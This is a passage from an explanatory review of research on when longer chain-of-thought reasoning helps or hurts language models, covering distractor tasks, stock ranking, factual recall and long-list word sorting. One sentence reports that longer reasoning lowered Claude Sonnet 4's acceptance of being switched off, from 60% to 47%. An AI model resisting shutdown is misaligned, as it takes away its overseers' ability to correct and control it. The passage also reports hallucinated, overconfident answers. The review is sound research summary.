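The researchers varied the length of the reasoning in two ways. In the controlled runs, they asked for more or less reasoning through the prompt and the model's settings. In the natural runs, they didn't mention length. They sampled five responses to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest, and compared accuracy at each rank.

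With reasoning off, Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time. In the controlled runs, its accuracy fell as its reasoning got longer, to 85–90% with numerical distractors and about 80% with code distractors. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy with five numerical distractors fell from 70% for its shortest responses to 30% for its longest, but only in the natural runs. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and its accuracy rose with longer reasoning in the controlled runs with code distractors.

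The chains show that the model fails because it tends to use everything in the prompt. It starts with the irrelevant details, brings up the simple answer, and then returns to the details. A longer chain gives it more opportunities to return to them.

A familiar problem can mislead a model in a similar way. The birthday paradox is that in a group of only 23 people, there is about a 50% chance that two share a birthday. One question describes a room of people with these odds but asks how many rooms there are. Models often recognised the paradox and began a complicated calculation. In the controlled runs, o3 did better when the researchers added distractors, probably because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

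### Grades and logic puzzles

Gema and colleagues also had models predict students' grades from habits such as study time, sleep and stress. In the real data, study time had the strongest correlation with grades, at 0.73 (1 would be a perfect correlation). As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Results for other models varied, and Qwen3-32B improved. When the prompt included 8 or 16 students with their actual grades, the problem largely disappeared. Without such examples, a model can find a plausible reason for any habit to matter but has no data to test it against.

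The third kind of task was a set of 200 logic puzzles, whose clues determine, for example, who has which job and lives in which house. Gema and colleagues estimate that even the largest takes only about 6,400 tokens to solve, well within the budget of 16,000. In the natural runs, longer responses were less accurate. In the longest ones, the model often tested one hypothesis after another and treated deductions it had already made as uncertain. The controlled runs were much less consistent, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy rose, fell and rose again as the budget grew.

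Natural runs can't show that length causes the errors. A model that makes a mistake early in a puzzle will run into contradictions and write more while trying to resolve them, so the length may be a result of the error. The controlled runs are better evidence, and in them the harm is clearest for Claude models on the counting questions. However, the prompts for longer reasoning used phrases such as "think harder", which may have suggested that the question was more difficult than it looked.

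Longer reasoning can also change answers that are neither right nor wrong. When the researchers asked models about being switched off, the share of answers accepting it fell from 60% to 47% with longer reasoning for Claude Sonnet 4, and rose slightly for o3, from 72% to 76%.

### Distractors and effort settings in 2026

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added irrelevant text to 11 existing tests of reasoning, document search, tool use and social bias. Passages that resembled the question but didn't help to answer it did the most harm, lowering Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0. On the 2025 AIME, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 76.0% to 41.4%, while gpt-oss-120b fell only from 93.0% to 90.0%. When the prompt contained irrelevant text, longer responses were less accurate, though this doesn't show whether length was the cause.

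Training can reduce the damage. Ordinary reward training with similar distractors raised Qwen3-4B's average score on the misleading passages from 24.6 to 31.5. Adding a reward for picking out the useful information in the chain raised it to 33.4.

All of these models date from 2025. Newer models also scored lower at higher effort settings in several tests, but many of the drops could be due to chance. In *Reveree* (2026), which tests how well agents work out how compiled programs work, Claude Opus scored 0.517 at low effort, 0.483 at high and 0.448 at extra-high. These scores match 15, 14 and 13 successes out of 29, so each drop may mean only one fewer problem solved.

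*Bench the Weights* (2026) gave agents 25 minutes to find faults in neural networks. Gemini 4 Neon scored lower at xhigh effort (28%) than at medium (37%), although it fully solved the problem in 24 of 84 attempts at xhigh, against 22 at medium. The time limit may have penalised long reasoning. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 12% at low effort to 24% at xhigh on a smaller set of nine problems.

*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) reports that a higher effort setting often fails some tasks that a lower setting solved, even when it solves more tasks in total. The paper notes that ordinary variation between runs can produce such reversals even if raising effort never lowers the chance of success.

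### Ranking stocks

A model predicting stock returns can't check its reasoning against the outcome, which hasn't happened yet. In *The Price of Thought*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested whether more reasoning still helps by changing only the model's reasoning setting. On each of 241 trading days in 2024, the model scored 100 US stocks by how well it expected them to do over the next five days. A program bought the ten highest-scoring stocks, bet against the ten lowest, held each position for five days and subtracted trading costs.

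Chen and Wang tested DeepSeek-Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on three kinds of input: figures on past prices and trading, news articles, and the same articles without company names. For each model and input, they compared low reasoning effort with no reasoning or, for Gemini, with its minimal setting.

None of the nine comparisons showed a reliable gain. Six estimates were positive and three negative, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The largest estimated gain, for DeepSeek with the price figures, was 6.2 basis points (0.062 percentage points) a day. This would add up to about 15 percentage points over a year, but the interval ran from −7.2 to +19.6 basis points a day. The study's 808,800 predictions combine into only 241 daily returns, which is too few to detect even quite valuable effects. Chen and Wang therefore conclude that they found no reliable benefit,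 not that the effect is zero.

The researchers also ran each model three times on 48 of the dates. With the anonymised news, DeepSeek earned 9.0 basis points a day less at low effort than with no reasoning (interval for the difference −16.2 to −1.8), and low effort did worse in all three runs. Over the whole year, however, the same comparison showed a gain of 1.4 basis points, so the loss may be specific to those dates. At maximum effort, DeepSeek did no better than with no reasoning on any of the three inputs.

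DeepSeek averaged about 17,000 reasoning tokens for each list of 25 stocks, even counting the runs without reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort used about 90, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of long reasoning.

The inputs may have contained too little information about future prices for more reasoning to help. Of the 18 portfolios in the main comparison, 13 lost money on average, whatever the reasoning setting.

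In *Quant-Arena* (2026), models designed whole trading strategies, and six of nine did best at a reasoning setting below their highest. More effort still helped OpenAI's Astra, one of the six, up to a point. Its score rose from 43.70 at high effort to 51.29 at a higher setting, where it added a rule that kept the strategy in cash on most days. A single design choice like this can change a strategy's score a great deal, so these results are a poor guide to the general effect of reasoning.

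### Recalling facts

In 2024, Zayne Sprague and colleagues concluded in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* that chains of thought help mainly with mathematics and symbolic reasoning. Some later models also benefit a lot from reasoning on factual questions. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, GPT-5 answered 20.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly with no reasoning tokens and 41.4% with an average of 477. Its share of wrong answers fell from 24.5% to 14.9%, and it declined to answer the remaining questions. Qwen3-8B, which answered far fewer questions correctly, gained nothing from reasoning.

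To explain such gains, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes facts that a model has stored from facts that it can recall. The researchers tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the original text up to a name or date, which it had to supply without reasoning. To test recall, they asked four questions about each fact without that text, two of them in the reverse direction. A model may know where Oasis played its first gig, for example, but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

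GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning, the strongest models still failed to recall a quarter to a third of all facts, but with reasoning they failed on only 11% to 12%. Reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5% to 20% of those they hadn't stored. It helped most where recall was weakest. Gemini 3 Pro gained 20.1 points on facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 11.3 on facts from popular ones.

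This is good evidence that reasoning helps models retrieve stored facts. It isn't conclusive, because those facts may also be easier to guess or to infer from other facts.

Gekhman and colleagues came to a similar conclusion by sampling up to 100 answers per question. Reasoning consistently raised the share of questions with at least one correct answer, nearly doubling it for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified. This advantage often grew with more attempts, so sharpening is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Questions that required several steps didn't benefit more than simple ones, although the set contained few of them.

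In a simulation, choosing only reasoning chains whose stated facts were all correct raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on SimpleQA Verified from 27.9% to 31.3%.

### More reasoning, more invented answers

Once a model has reasoned a little about a factual question, further reasoning rarely helps it find the answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* reports that, for most of the 14 models tested, more reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy and often led to more wrong answers. When gpt-oss-20b used over eight times as many reasoning tokens, its share of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points. The model was told to answer only when sure, and 95% of the new wrong answers were to questions it had declined at low reasoning effort.

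In one chain, gpt-oss-20b had to recall when a researcher received an honour. It began with "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details, and ended up "fairly sure". Grok-3 mini, by contrast, gave fewer wrong answers when it reasoned longer, mainly because it declined more questions.

The paper also proves a limit for facts that a model can't work out from anything else. Suppose the correct answer is equally likely to be any of *m* candidates, and the trained model contains *I* bits of information about it. However much the model writes, its error rate is then at least

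1 − (I + 1) / log₂ m

If a model has to choose among 1,024 candidate answers with no information about which is correct, it must be wrong at least 90% of the time. With 5 bits of information, that minimum falls to 40%. This limit is why reasoning can't supply a fact that training left out, but it doesn't prevent a model from retrieving a fact it has stored.

A search tool can supply the missing information. The researchers tested GPT-5 mini on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and roughly halved the share of wrong answers. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged, and the share of wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points.

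### Five words in alphabetical order

Some tasks outside mathematics depend heavily on reasoning. PredicateLongBench, a test that Jain and Velingker (2026) introduce in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PREDICATELONGBENCH*, gives a model a list of about 26,000 random words, or roughly 128,000 tokens. The model has to find the only five neighbouring words that are in alphabetical order. In easier versions, each of the five words has to meet a condition of its own, such as containing certain letters. The table shows accuracy with little or no reasoning and at high effort:

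| Task | Claude Opus 4.6, none → high | GPT-5.4, none → high | Gemini 3.1 Pro, low → high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five words that each meet a condition | 53% → 87% | 96% → 95% | 91% → 93% |
| Five words in alphabetical order | 25% → 97% | 2% → 62% | 45% → 43% |
| Same, with eight almost-sorted decoys spread through the list | 0% → 1% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 2% |
| Same, with the decoys close to the answer | 30% → 98% | 5% → 70% | 5% → 64% |
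| Longest run in alphabetical order | 5% → 23% | 0% → 12% | 15% → 2% |

In the first task, a model can check each word separately, and GPT-5.4 did so almost perfectly without reasoning. Claude's failures on this task were all refusals to answer. Finding the run of five words in alphabetical order requires comparing neighbouring words, and such a list contains hundreds of sorted runs of four by chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude needed reasoning for this task.

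The model can't check the whole list in its chain of thought, because Jain and Velingker limited output to 16,000 tokens, an eighth of the list's length. It presumably finds promising places without writing anything down, then uses the chain of thought to compare them. This would also explain why decoys close to the answer did so little harm, since the model then had only one part of the list to examine.

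The output limit lowered many of the scores. When Jain and Velingker raised it to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4's accuracy on the basic sorting task rose from 62% to 92%. When they used shorter words, fitting 60,000 of them into the same number of tokens, accuracy dropped to 10%. The limit may also explain why Gemini did worse at high effort than at low effort on some tasks.

These are lists of words, not ordinary documents. A version with words taken in order from real documents gave similar results, with accuracy rising from 1% to 36% for GPT-5.4 and from 10% to 61% for Claude.

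### When a chain can help

One possible rule is that a chain helps when the model can split a problem into steps it can check and has the information it needs. The rule fits word sorting, where a model can compare one pair at a time. It also fits stock prices and the questions GPT-5 mini couldn't answer without search, where the information was probably missing.

The information also has to be in a form the model can use. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), the answers to 85 questions were visible in images. Raising GPT-5.5's effort from none to xhigh increased the cost per question nearly a hundredfold, but accuracy rose only from 2.4% to 10.6%, or from two correct answers to nine. Claude Fable 5 was no more accurate at 31 times the cost. The paper attributes the failures to models not extracting the right details from the image, which more reasoning about the wrong details cannot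 fix.

Reasoning also adds little when a model already does well without much of it. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* tested whether models could tell which meaning of a word a sentence uses. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.7% at low reasoning effort and 94.6% at xhigh. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tested whether models could work out what context-dependent words such as "this" or "here" refer to. GPT-5.2 rose from 15.6% without reasoning to 94.2% at xhigh, but Gemini 3 Pro reached 96.5% at low effort and did slightly worse at high. Whether a task involves language or mathematics is therefore a poor guide to how much a model will gain from reasoning.

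The rule doesn't cover simple factual questions, which have no steps to check. Reasoning helps with these questions because generating related facts, or even filler, makes a stored answer easier to retrieve. The rule also fails for the question about counting an apple and an orange, where all the information is available and the count is easy to check. The difficulty is ignoring the rest of the prompt, and longer reasoning gives the model more chances to use those irrelevant details.

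The gain from longer reasoning depends on both the task and whether the model has learned to use a longer chain of reasoning for that kind of work. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tests the scientific judgement of agents that carry out experiments. Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning, while the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not. Qwen3.8 wrote long chains but still scored low.
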